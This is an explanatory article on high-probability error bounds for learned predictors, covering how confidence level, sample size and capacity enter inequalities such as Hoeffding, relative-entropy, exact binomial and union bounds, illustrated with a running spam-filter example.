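# High-probability error bounds for learned predictors: how confidence, sample size and capacity enter the inequality

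## What the inequality says

A machine-learning system learns a rule from examples, and people then apply the rule to new cases. They can measure the rule's error rate on the examples, but they don't know its error rate on new cases, which is what matters. A generalization bound is an inequality in which the error rate on new cases is at most the error rate on the examples plus an allowance. It holds with a probability that the user chooses in advance, such as 95%. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that treats learning as inference from random data, has produced many such inequalities. They share this form and differ mainly in the formula for the allowance.

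The subject has two origins. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) started from Bernoulli's theorem, which says that the frequency of an event in independent trials approaches its probability. They asked when this holds for a whole class of events at once, using the same sample. If each event is a particular classifier making a mistake, their theorem applies to learning. Valiant (1984), a computer scientist, asked in *A Theory of the Learnable* which classes of logical rules a program can learn in a feasible number of steps, with high probability and small error. Researchers now call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

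### Risk and empirical risk

A predictor is a function h that takes an input, such as an e-mail, and returns an answer, such as "spam" or "not spam". A loss function scores the answer against the correct one. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The data come from an unknown probability distribution D over pairs of input and correct answer. An i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) sample consists of n such pairs, each drawn from D independently of the others. The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new pair from D, which under the zero-one loss is the true error rate. The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss of h on a given set of examples, and the generalization gap is R(h) − R̂(h).

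The running example is a spam filter that gets 200 of 10,000 labelled e-mails wrong, so its empirical risk is 2%. Its owner wants an error bound that fails with probability at most 5%. What the owner can conclude also depends on whether the e-mails were used in any way to choose the filter.

If someone wrote the filter before the e-mails were collected, each e-mail is like a flip of a biased coin, where the probability of an error is the filter's risk, and 2% is an unbiased estimate of that risk. Usually, though, a learning algorithm picked the filter because it did well on those same e-mails, so 2% tends to be too low. The empirical risk is then a biased estimator of the risk, as *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) notes before defining its bounds.

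A predictor's empirical risk can be far below its risk. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi give the extreme case in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, one can always construct a function that gives the correct label on every training example and the wrong label everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0 and, under mild conditions on D, its risk is 1. In a less extreme case, closer to practice, a thousand candidate filters all have a risk of exactly 3% and make their mistakes independently. On 10,000 e-mails, their observed error rates scatter around 3% with a standard deviation of about 0.17 percentage points, and the lowest will typically be near 2.45%. The filter with that rate did better only by chance, and on the next batch of mail its error rate will be back at about 3%.

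### The general form, term by term

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε(n, δ, capacity).

The left-hand side is never known. On the right-hand side, R̂(h) and n are observed. In the running example, the owner of the filter counts 200 mistakes in 10,000 e-mails. The failure probability δ is an upper limit on the probability that the inequality is false, and the user must choose it before looking at the data. Here δ is 0.05, so the confidence level, 1 − δ, is 95%.

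Capacity measures how many different predictors the learner could have produced. For a learner that picks from a finite list, it can be the length of the list. For infinite classes, the classic measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The user must calculate capacity from a description of the learner as it stood before the data arrived. A researcher who tries forty network designs on the same examples and reports the capacity of the winning design understates the learner's capacity.

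The allowance ε is calculated from these quantities. It shrinks as n grows, and it grows when the user chooses a smaller δ or gives the learner more freedom. These quantities are the bound's control variables, a term that has a different meaning in regression analysis.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that the user has to make only one assumption that cannot be checked, which is that the examples are drawn independently from D. The user does not have to assume anything about the shape of D or that a correct rule exists. Langford's example is a classifier that predicts rain from air pressure and cloud cover. Successive days are not independent, so the assumption becomes reasonable only for days well apart. Bousquet and colleagues explain both halves of "i.i.d.": independence means that each new observation carries as much information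 as it can, and identical distribution means that the observations are about the same thing the predictor will later face.

The inequality is one-sided. A two-sided version also limits how far the risk can fall below the observed error, but it divides δ between the two directions. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the upper bound is the one of interest for most purposes.

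A bound is computable if the user can evaluate its whole right-hand side from the data and the choices already made. Many theorems do not give computable bounds. Some contain constants that are proved to exist but are not given values. Others compare the risk of the learned predictor with that of the best predictor in the class, or with the lowest risk that any function could reach. Bousquet and colleagues list both kinds of comparison beside the form above. These comparisons are useful for judging an algorithm, but they yield no number for a particular filter because the reference risk depends on the unknown D. A certificate is the number that a computable bound gives for one particular predictor. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) uses the word in this sense when it restricts its subject to "computable numerical certificates for a fixed trained predictor".

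A bound can be computable and still be uninformative. If ε is 0.01, the spam filter has a certificate of 3%. If ε is 1.3, the certificate is 132%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. A bound is vacuous when it is no better than what one knows without data. For a two-class problem, the threshold is usually 50%, the error rate of a coin flip. Bazinet and colleagues sort the main families of bounds for deep neural networks by whether they are computable and whether they are non-vacuous. In their table, bounds based on the VC dimension fail both tests, while bounds based on the size of the network's weights are computable but vacuous. Several other families pass both tests but require restrictions on the model or extra data.

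### Names that collide

The literature uses the word "confidence" for three different parts of this general form. Langford and *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) both use the phrase "a confidence δ", and Bazinet and colleagues call δ the "confidence parameter". In such works, a confidence of 0.05 is what a statistician would call a confidence level of 95%. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, writes η for δ and calls the allowance ε alone the "confidence interval". He calls the sum of empirical risk and allowance the "guaranteed risk". In ordinary statistics, a confidence interval is the whole range of values that the data leave open for the unknown quantity. For the one-sided bound, that range would be from 0 to R̂(h) + ε.

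"Generalization error" also has more than one meaning. Langford records it as another name for the true error rate, while *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses it for a bound on the difference between true and training error. That difference can be small even when the true error is large. For example, it is zero for a mail filter that is wrong half the time on both the training examples and new mail. The letter h stands for a predictor in most recent work, for the VC dimension in Vapnik, and in Valiant for a single parameter that controls both accuracy and confidence.

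### What the 95% refers to

The probability in "with probability at least 95%" is over draws of the sample. For a filter written in advance, R(h) is a fixed number, but the e-mails change from one draw to the next, so the empirical risk and the right-hand side of the inequality change too. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* rewords the bound to make clear that the empirical loss is the random quantity: with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical loss does not underestimate the expected loss by more than ε.

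If a thousand teams each gather their own sample of 10,000 e-mails and compute a 95% bound, on average at most fifty of them will get a false bound, and those teams can't tell from their own data. The 95% describes the procedure they all followed. Once a team has computed a bound of, say, 4%, the claim that the risk is at most 4% is either true or false, and the theorem doesn't give a probability that it is true.

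Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) argue this point at length for confidence intervals in general in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, and their whole argument applies here. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who invented the method in the 1930s, had already considered whether a particular computed interval contains the true value with the stated probability. His answer was "obviously in the negative". To see why, suppose a procedure ignores the e-mails and rolls a twenty-sided die. On a 1, it announces that the filter's risk is 0, and on any other number it announces that the risk is at most 100%. This is a valid 95% bound for every filter, but nobody who has seen the die would give either announcement a 95% chance of being true.

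Morey and colleagues give a more realistic example. A lost submersible is 10 metres long, with its rescue hatch in the middle, and two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. The stretch between the bubbles contains the hatch half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence interval. But when the bubbles are half a metre apart, the interval contains the hatch only about 5% of the time, and when they are more than 5 metres apart, it always does. The 50% is a correct long-run average, but because the rescuers can see the distance between the bubbles, it is useless as a measure of how confident they should be about the particular pair they see.

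People misread this routinely. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review 55 surveys of how students and professionals interpret statistical results. In the best-known test on confidence intervals, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about one interval, all of them false. One was that the true mean lay inside the interval with 95% probability. About 2% of the participants recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. (Some later researchers have criticised the questionnaire, but other instruments found similar trouble.)

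Most of these people had in mind a Bayesian credible statement, which holds the data fixed and treats the risk as uncertain. It needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the risk before any data are seen. If the prior is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a filter written in advance, then 200 mistakes in 10,000 e-mails give a 95% probability that the risk is below about 2.25%. This probability applies to this filter and this sample, but it is only as reliable as the prior. An engineer with strong grounds to expect a risk near 5% would get a different figure from the same e-mails. The high-probability bound needs no prior and holds whatever the risk is. A frequentist calculation may give nearly the same number as the Bayesian one, but the two claims would still differ.

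Neyman interpreted a 95% confidence interval as a policy of behaving as if each computed statement were true, which over many uses will go wrong at most 5% of the time. Given this interpretation, *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* seems too harsh in saying that an interval's meaning is "impossible to describe" once actual numbers replace the formula. The policy is useful to someone who certifies many filters, but the 5% limit holds only if every bound computed under the policy is counted. If a company computes a hundred certificates and publishes the five most impressive, the limit does not apply to those five.

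### Average error and single answers

The inequality involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The failure probability δ concerns the draw of the sample, and the risk concerns the draw of one new example after the predictor is fixed. Valiant's original definition used a single parameter h for both, requiring a learner to produce, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, a predictor that errs on at most a fraction 1/h of the relevant cases. Valiant acknowledged in the same paper that two independent parameters would be more precise.

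Valiant's urn example shows the difference between confidence and error. An urn holds a huge number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions, and someone draws a sample to learn which types there are. About 2h(S + ln h) draws are always enough for the sample to include, with probability above 1 − 1/h, the types of all but a fraction 1/h of the marbles. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. The confidence is the 99% chance of drawing a good sample, and the error is the share of the urn, up to 1%, that even a good sample may miss. The missed marbles may all be of one type.

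A certificate of 3% for the spam filter limits the share of all future mail that the filter misfiles. It does not guarantee that each e-mail has at most a 3% chance of a wrong label. If messages in Welsh make up 2% of the traffic, the filter could misfile every one of them and the certificate would still hold.

A predictor that is best on average over all inputs need not be best in any given region, so Vapnik proposed bounding a local risk, the average loss over a neighbourhood of some input. The bound holds simultaneously for all functions in the class and all neighbourhood sizes. A smaller neighbourhood allows a better fit but increases the allowance in the bound, because fewer examples fall inside it. On handwritten digits from US mail, with 9,709 training examples, a neural network trained in the ordinary way misread 5.1% of the test digits, and the best local method misread 3.3%. These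 are measured error rates, not guarantees, and even a local risk is still an average over a neighbourhood. Guarantees about coverage, the probability that a predicted set of answers contains the right one, require a different kind of theorem.

### One predictor, every predictor, one algorithm

The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" does not specify which predictors the inequality covers. There are three possible readings, which differ in where they introduce the predictor. Each is meant to hold for every distribution D.

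- Fixed predictor: for every h, Pr( R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Uniform bound: Pr( for every h in the class, R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Output of one algorithm A on the sample S: Pr( R(A(S)) ≤ R̂(A(S)) + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first two lines contain the same words in a different order, which changes their meaning. Each predictor has its own set of bad samples, on which it looks much better than it is. The fixed-predictor theorem limits the probability of each such set to δ but allows the sets to differ between predictors, which Bousquet and colleagues identify as its severe limitation. At δ = 0.05, the bad sets of twenty filters cover every possible sample if each has the full 5% probability and none overlap. Whatever e-mails arrive, one of the twenty filters then has a false bound, and an algorithm that looks for low empirical risk may choose that filter.

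A uniform bound rules this out by limiting the probability that at least one predictor in the class has a bad sample. It therefore covers whichever predictor the user picks, even if the choice depends on the data. This requires a larger ε, and how much larger depends on the capacity of the class. If the class contains every possible function, no useful ε exists, because the class includes the memorising function described earlier.

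Langford applies both theorems to one small example. A classifier that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 days, and δ is 0.1. If the days were fresh test data, an approximate two-sided calculation gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.50 for the true error rate. If they were training data, a uniform theorem applies, in which the user distributes a total weight of 1 over the classifiers before seeing the sample. With a weight of 0.1 on "no rain", the same calculation gives 0.22 to 0.54. This interval is wider, even though the classifier and its 38 mistakes are the same, because the user was free to choose another classifier.

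In that theorem the allowance ε depends on the classifier, and it is smaller for classifiers given more weight in advance. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reserves "uniform" for bounds whose allowance is the same for every predictor and calls the others non-uniform. Both kinds hold for all predictors at once, so they apply even to a predictor chosen after seeing the data, and both are uniform in the broader sense of the second line above.

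The third order gives a bound for only one learning algorithm. It follows from a uniform bound, since A(S) is a member of the class, but it can hold with a much smaller ε. Suppose an algorithm has an enormous class available but ignores the data and always returns the same filter. A uniform bound still has to account for the whole class, but a bound for this algorithm needs no capacity term, because the output is a fixed predictor. Real algorithms are less constrained, and theorems of this type use whatever constraints the algorithm has. Stability bounds, which *Generalization bounds for deep learning* gives as an example, rely on the output not depending strongly on the sample. The disadvantage is that the guarantee covers only the algorithm as analysed, so it no longer applies if a user adjusts the result by hand afterwards.

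One can also approach the third order from the second. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* describes how to remove from the class every predictor that the algorithm would not return on a typical sample, and then bound the rest uniformly. This gives the tightest bound that uniform convergence can give for that algorithm and distribution, because if any more predictors were removed, the bound would no longer cover the algorithm's own output.

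If the 10,000 e-mails had no influence on the choice of spam filter, they are a held-out set, so the fixed-predictor theorem applies and ε depends only on n and δ. If the filter learned from them, the bound must come from a theorem of the second or third kind, and the same 2% supports a weaker conclusion.

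## Sample size and confidence: testing one fixed predictor

If the spam filter's risk were very high, it would rarely make only 200 mistakes on 10,000 held-out e-mails. An upper bound on the risk is therefore the value of p at which the probability of 200 or fewer mistakes falls to δ. The bounds below all use this reasoning but differ in how accurately they calculate the probability.

### From Markov's inequality to relative entropy

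The derivation starts from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative random quantity with mean μ is at least a with probability at most μ/a. For example, at most a tenth of a town's households can earn at least ten times the average income, because otherwise those households alone would earn more than the whole town.

Let K be the number of mistakes in n e-mails and k the number observed. Applying Markov's inequality to K is no use, since it limits how often K is large and the danger is that K comes out misleadingly small. The trick is to apply it to e^(−λK) for some positive λ, which is large when K is small. The events K ≤ k and e^(−λK) ≥ e^(−λk) are the same, so

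Pr(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) · E[e^(−λK)].

This is where independence comes in. Each e-mail multiplies e^(−λK) by e^(−λ) with probability p and by 1 otherwise, and for independent e-mails the mean of the product is the product of the means, (1 − p + p·e^(−λ))ⁿ. The inequality holds for every λ, so one may choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. With q = k/n, that choice is e^λ = p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)), and substituting it gives the Chernoff bound in the form that Langford uses. For q < p,

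Pr(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(−n·KL(q‖p)), where KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

KL is the relative entropy between two coins, one with an error frequency of q and one with p. It is 0 when they agree and grows as they move apart. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a bound on the risk: with probability at least 1 − δ, either R is no larger than R̂ or

KL(R̂‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

The certificate is the largest R that satisfies this inequality. It has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. For the spam filter, the right-hand side is ln(20)/10,000, or about 0.0003, and the certificate is 2.36%.

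Hoeffding's square root comes from one more simplification. Relative entropy is never less than 2(p − q)², and putting this in place of KL gives

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

The allowance for the filter is √(2.996/20,000), or 1.22 percentage points, so the certificate rises to 3.22%.

### What the steps give away

The last simplification loosens the bound the most here. When p is close to q, relative entropy is roughly (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), where p(1 − p) is the variance of the loss on one e-mail. Replacing it with 2(p − q)² amounts to setting that variance to 1/4, its largest possible value, which occurs at p = 1/2. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) attributes the failure of Hoeffding's interval to narrow for low-variance data to this worst-case variance. At a risk of 2%, the true variance is about 0.02, a thirteenth of 1/4. The margin scales with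 the square root of the variance, so Hoeffding's is more than three times too wide.

Markov's inequality also loosens the bound, because it replaces a quantity that is 1 when K ≤ k and 0 otherwise with an exponential curve that lies above it almost everywhere. An exact calculation, described next, gives 2.25%, so this step adds about 0.11 percentage points to the filter's bound and the square root adds a further 0.86. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information on trajectories*, traces the slack in a more general version of Hoeffding's inequality to three sources: the relaxation of the event, an exponential weighting that is not the ideal one, and an upper bound in place of the exact generating function. In the derivation above, the first two come from the Markov step and the third from the square root.

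Langford also lists R̂ + √(2R̂·ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n as an upper limit on the exact bound. This formula keeps most of the exact bound's accuracy, and for the filter it gives 2.41%. Its middle term shrinks with the observed error, so for a very good predictor the allowance falls almost in proportion to 1/n, while Hoeffding's falls only as 1/√n.

Hoeffding's inequality and the relative-entropy bound hold for any loss between 0 and 1, such as a partial-credit score, but the exact calculation needs a loss that is always 0 or 1.

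### Inverting the binomial tail

A zero-one loss allows an exact bound, because the number of mistakes has a binomial distribution. For any candidate risk p, a computer can add up the probabilities of 0 through k mistakes. The bound is the largest p at which this sum is at least δ. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934, and Langford calls it binomial tail inversion. If the filter's risk were 2.25%, it would make 225 mistakes on average and 200 or fewer about 5% of the time. At any higher risk, 200 or fewer mistakes would be less likely than that, so the certificate is 2.25%.

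Whatever the true risk is, some error counts are so low that the filter produces them, or anything lower, with probability below δ. The computed bound falls below the true risk only for those counts, so it is false with probability at most δ.

No other valid method can do much better. Suppose another method's bound never decreases as the number of mistakes rises, and it gives 2.2% after 200 mistakes. If the true risk is 2.23%, the filter makes 200 or fewer mistakes with a probability above 5%, and each time it does, the method's bound is at most 2.2%, which is too low. The method is therefore not a valid 95% bound. Scholz (2007) states equivalently that, over all possible risks, the lowest probability that the one-sided bound holds is exactly the chosen confidence level. Langford describes the bound as "essentially, perfectly tight".

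The word "essentially" is needed because the number of mistakes is always a whole number. At most values of the risk, no count has a tail probability of exactly δ, so the bound fails with probability slightly below δ. A software package from TRI-ML, a research group at Toyota, computes bounds whose coverage equals the target exactly. With whole-number counts, a method can achieve this at every value of the risk only by adding randomness of its own, which few people would want in a safety certificate.

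The gain from exact calculation depends on the error rate. Langford's rain classifier made 38 errors in 100 days, and its exact interval is 0.30 to 0.47, compared with 0.26 to 0.50 from the square-root formula. The upper margin shrinks from 12 points to 9, while the spam filter's shrinks from 1.22 points to 0.25. With 38% errors, the variance is close to its maximum of 1/4, so assuming the worst-case variance widens the interval very little, and nearly all of the extra width comes from Markov's inequality.

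### The price of confidence and of precision

The failure probability appears in all these formulas only through ln(1/δ), because the probability of a misleadingly low count falls exponentially as the gap widens. If the owner of the filter wants δ to be one in a million instead of one in twenty, the logarithm rises from 3.0 to 13.8. Hoeffding's margin grows with the square root of the logarithm, from 1.22 to 2.63 points, so making failure 50,000 times less likely a little more than doubles the margin. The exact margin triples, from 0.25 to 0.75 points, but the certificate is still only 2.75%. To keep Hoeffding's margin at 1.22 points with the smaller δ, the owner would need about 46,000 e-mails.

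The figure of one in a million limits only the probability of an unlucky draw. It is surely far more likely that someone mislabelled a batch of the e-mails or took them from the wrong mailbox, and no choice of δ reduces that probability. Making δ much smaller requires few extra examples, which is more useful when δ is divided among many statements that must all hold at once.

The number of e-mails required grows faster with precision than with confidence. Halving Hoeffding's margin takes four times as many e-mails, and dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many. At 95% confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 e-mails, and a margin of a tenth of a point requires 1.5 million.

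### When no failures occur

For a predictor that made no mistakes at all, the exact bound has a simple form. The probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals δ when p = 1 − δ^(1/n). Since (1 − p)ⁿ is at most e^(−pn), this gives

R ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so after n trials without an error, the risk is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten thousand e-mails classified without an error would certify a risk of at most 0.03%. The relative-entropy bound gives the same answer as the exact one here, but Hoeffding's still adds 1.22 percentage points, about forty times as much. The gap is also large in small samples. *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds* (Kääriäinen and Langford, 2005) plots the Hoeffding and exact margins for δ = 0.1 and up to 50 examples. At 50 examples with no errors, the formulas give about 15 points for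 Hoeffding's bound and 4.5 for the exact one.

A two-sided interval has a slightly higher upper limit than a one-sided interval at the same confidence. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), on comparing language models, gives the 95% two-sided upper limit for n independent draws with no disagreements as 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The rate of disagreement could be as high as 37% after 8 draws and 5.6% after 64.

Suppose a failure is so serious that its rate must be below one in a million. The rule requires about 3.0 million trials without a failure at 95% confidence, and 13.8 million at δ = 10⁻⁶. If one failure occurs, the 95% requirement rises to 4.7 million trials. Hoeffding's formula would require 1.5 trillion trials at 95% confidence, even with no failures. A person who needs ten seconds to judge each trial would take about four years of full-time work to judge three million.

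A system that only just meets the standard will also nearly always fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it gets through three million trials without a failure only 5% of the time. To pass with 95% probability, its true rate would have to be about one in 58 million. Direct testing can therefore rule out fairly common failures, but for rare ones it is practical only where trials are cheap, a machine can judge them, and the system is much better than the standard requires. A tester who can't run millions of trials needs other evidence, such as an argument about how the system works or a test that makes the rare failure more frequent. Such a test needs a further argument to relate its failure rate to the rate in use, because the bound applies only to the distribution from which the trials were drawn.

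### Guaranteed coverage or shorter intervals

Few people who report test-set results use the exact bound. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent losses is nearly normally distributed. The 95% interval is then R̂ ± 1.96·√(R̂(1 − R̂)/n). After a perfect score, the estimated variance is 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point. Kääriäinen and Langford cite "1.00 ± 0.0" as an example of what people report as a result.

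Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how much this matters for language-model benchmarks, many of which now have only tens or hundreds of questions. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, also missed it too often. On real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark and a 15-problem mathematics contest, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended outside the range 0 to 100%.

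The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the shortfall is worse for very good predictors. A predictor with a true risk of 2% answers 100 questions without a mistake about 13% of the time. The interval is then the single point 0, which misses the true risk, so the actual coverage is about 87%. Almost all of the misses make the predictor look safer than it is. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) had already described such coverage as erratic and found the usual textbook advice on when the normal interval is safe to use untrustworthy.

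Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior as a replacement. They prefer both to the exact interval, which they consider too wide. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it computes the standard error from each candidate risk p instead of from the observed error R̂, and keeps every p within 1.96 standard errors of R̂. The following 95% upper bounds, computed with the one-sided form of all five methods, show how much the choice of method matters.

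| Method | 200 errors in 10,000 | 38 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 0 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.22% | 50.2% | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| Relative entropy | 2.36% | 50.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Exact binomial | 2.25% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Wilson | 2.24% | 46.2% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Normal approximation | 2.23% | 46.0% | 4.3% | 0% |

With 10,000 e-mails, the last three methods agree to within 0.02 points. Bowyer and colleagues themselves accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. With 100 questions, the normal interval is clearly too optimistic for a good predictor, but the exact bound is at most half a point above Wilson's.

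Their simulation also favours the Bayesian intervals, because the main experiment drew the true accuracies from the prior those intervals assume, which gives them exactly the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues checked how much this mattered by drawing accuracies from three other distributions and by fixing them at 50%, 80% and 95%. With the other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though more data soon corrected this. They report much the same behaviour with fixed accuracies. So the case against the normal interval is solid, but the case against the exact interval depends on what the user wants the 95% to guarantee.

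The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every possible risk, and its coverage is higher for most risks. Wilson's coverage is near 95% on average but lower for some risks. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Wilson's coverage is usually within 2.5 points of the target, with a low of 89% for 11 examples and a true proportion of 95%. It calls the extra width of the exact interval a "modest cost", but prefers a third method, Agresti–Coull, because it combines high coverage with simplicity. Garthwaite et al. (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describe the same trade-off for one-sided bounds. It matters after a clean run (last column of the table), when Wilson's one-sided bound is about 2.7/n instead of 3/n. If the true risk is just above 2.7/n, a clean run has a probability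 of nearly 7%, and each one produces a false certificate.

Wilson's shorter interval is a sensible choice for error bars on a leaderboard, where many results appear side by side and nobody relies on any one limit. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) uses it for benchmarks of agents that operate a computer. The exact bound is a better choice for a certificate, because a certificate's purpose is to give a guarantee and the exact bound is looser by only a fraction of a point. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) shows that an exact interval needs a somewhat larger sample to reach the same expected length. None of these methods handles questions that come in related groups, such as several about one passage, because they all assume independence.

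### Stopping early

All the bounds so far require n to be fixed in advance. But labelling is expensive, and a tester may prefer to check the results as they come in and stop once the bound is low enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed-n interval may lose its coverage when the stopping point depends on the data. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, and the tester stops just when the results look best. With the ordinary 95% normal interval, ten evenly spaced looks give about a 19% chance that at least one interval misses.

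A confidence sequence solves this. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one for each sample size, such that

Pr(for every n ≥ 1, R is in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ.

As in a uniform bound, "for every" is inside the probability, but here it ranges over sample sizes instead of predictors. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that this is equivalent to validity at every stopping time, meaning any rule for stopping that uses only the data seen so far. The tester may stop when the results look good, continue when they look bad, or extend the test past its planned end, and the bound still holds.

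The standard construction replaces Markov's inequality with a version that covers all times at once. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe it as a betting game. For each candidate risk m, the tester starts with one dollar and bets on the coming losses at odds that would be fair if m were the true risk. If m is the true risk, no strategy makes money on average, so by Ville's inequality the money has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ dollars. With δ = 0.05, the tester discards each candidate for which the money reaches 20 dollars and keeps the rest. With probability at least 95%, the tester never discards the true risk. The tester can adapt the bets to the losses seen so far, so these intervals, unlike Hoeffding's intervals, are narrower when the losses vary little.

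These sequences have to be wider than fixed-n intervals. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an average of independent draws will eventually differ from its mean by more than any fixed number of standard errors. The width of a valid sequence, measured in standard errors, must therefore grow with n, though only as √(ln ln n).

How much this widens the interval depends on the construction. The simplest one, in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), gives each sample size n its own failure probability, 6δ/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to δ over all n, so Hoeffding's bound holds at every sample size simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. This raises the filter's one-sided margin at 10,000 e-mails from 1.22 to 3.3 points. A formula by Howard and colleagues, which divides the sample sizes into blocks of geometrically growing length, gives 2.0 points. They also let the user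 tune a confidence sequence to be narrowest near a planned sample size and wider elsewhere. Tuned for 10,000 e-mails, the two-sided margin is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.36 for the fixed-n Hoeffding interval. They report that a good sequence is less than twice as wide as the normal interval, which is narrower than Hoeffding's, over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

The gap between fixed-n and sequential bounds can be larger. *Bounded Loops* (2026), on controlling software agents, computes both upper bounds for two error rates on the same data. The fixed-n bounds are 6.6% and 7.4%, and the sequential bounds are 19.2% and 21.4%, nearly three times as large. It still recommends the sequential bounds for a test collection that will keep growing, because recomputing a fixed-n bound after each addition invalidates its stated confidence.

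Part of this extra width comes from keeping the intervals valid however long testing continues, which few testers need. The intervals in *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) are valid at every sample size from a starting point m up to a preset multiple of m. They are narrower as a result, but the guarantee is only approximate and improves as m grows. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) constructs sequences that stay close to the fixed-n Chernoff bound over a preset range and remain valid outside it. A tester who can schedule ten looks in advance can more simply use δ/10 at each, which gives the filter a Hoeffding margin of 1.6 points at 10,000 e-mails.

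## Capacity: bounds that cover every predictor in a class

Langford describes the test-set bound as a game in which a learner tries to convince a verifier of how much it has learned. The only rule is that the learner must commit to a classifier without knowing the test examples. Choosing a filter by its training error breaks this rule if the training examples are also used as the test examples.

The thousand filters described earlier all have a risk of exactly 3%. The luckiest makes about 245 mistakes on 10,000 e-mails, so the exact binomial bound puts its risk at no more than 2.72%, which is false. A 95% bound fails for up to fifty of the thousand filters on average, and whenever it fails for any, it fails for the filter with the fewest mistakes. An owner who picks that filter therefore gets a false bound almost every time. Hoeffding's bound gives 3.67%, which is true, but only because it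 allows for far more variance than these filters have. Near a risk of 50%, the variance is close to the maximum it allows for, and Hoeffding's bound can fail in the same way. If a million filters guess at random on 100 e-mails, the luckiest will make about 26 mistakes, and Hoeffding's fixed-predictor bound will put its risk at no more than 38% when the true risk is 50%.

*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) evaluates the fixed-predictor formula on training data in its simulations, but treats the result as a diagnostic whose coverage has to be measured.

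### The union bound

The owner needs a uniform bound because the chosen predictor and the observed error rates depend on the same random sample (*Statistical Machine Learning*, lecture slides).

The simplest repair uses the fact that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it doesn't require the events to be independent. If there are M candidates and each has a bound that fails with probability at most δ/M, then the probability that any of the M bounds fails is at most δ. Putting δ/M in place of δ in Hoeffding's inequality gives the following. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every one of the M predictors,

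R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln M + ln(1/δ))/2n).

If the owner chose the spam filter from a million candidates, the margin is 2.9 points instead of 1.22, and the certificate is 4.9%. For the million random guessers, the margin on 100 e-mails is 29 points, so the luckiest gets a certificate of 55%, which is true because its actual error rate is 50%.

The same substitution of δ/M for δ works in any fixed-predictor bound. With δ/M = 5 × 10⁻⁸, the exact binomial bound for the spam filter is 2.85%, compared with 2.25% for a single filter fixed in advance. Choosing among a million candidates raises the bound by only 0.6 percentage points because M enters through its logarithm. M must count every filter the algorithm could have chosen. If the algorithm evaluated only 300 of the million filters, M is still a million, because the data determined which 300 it evaluated.

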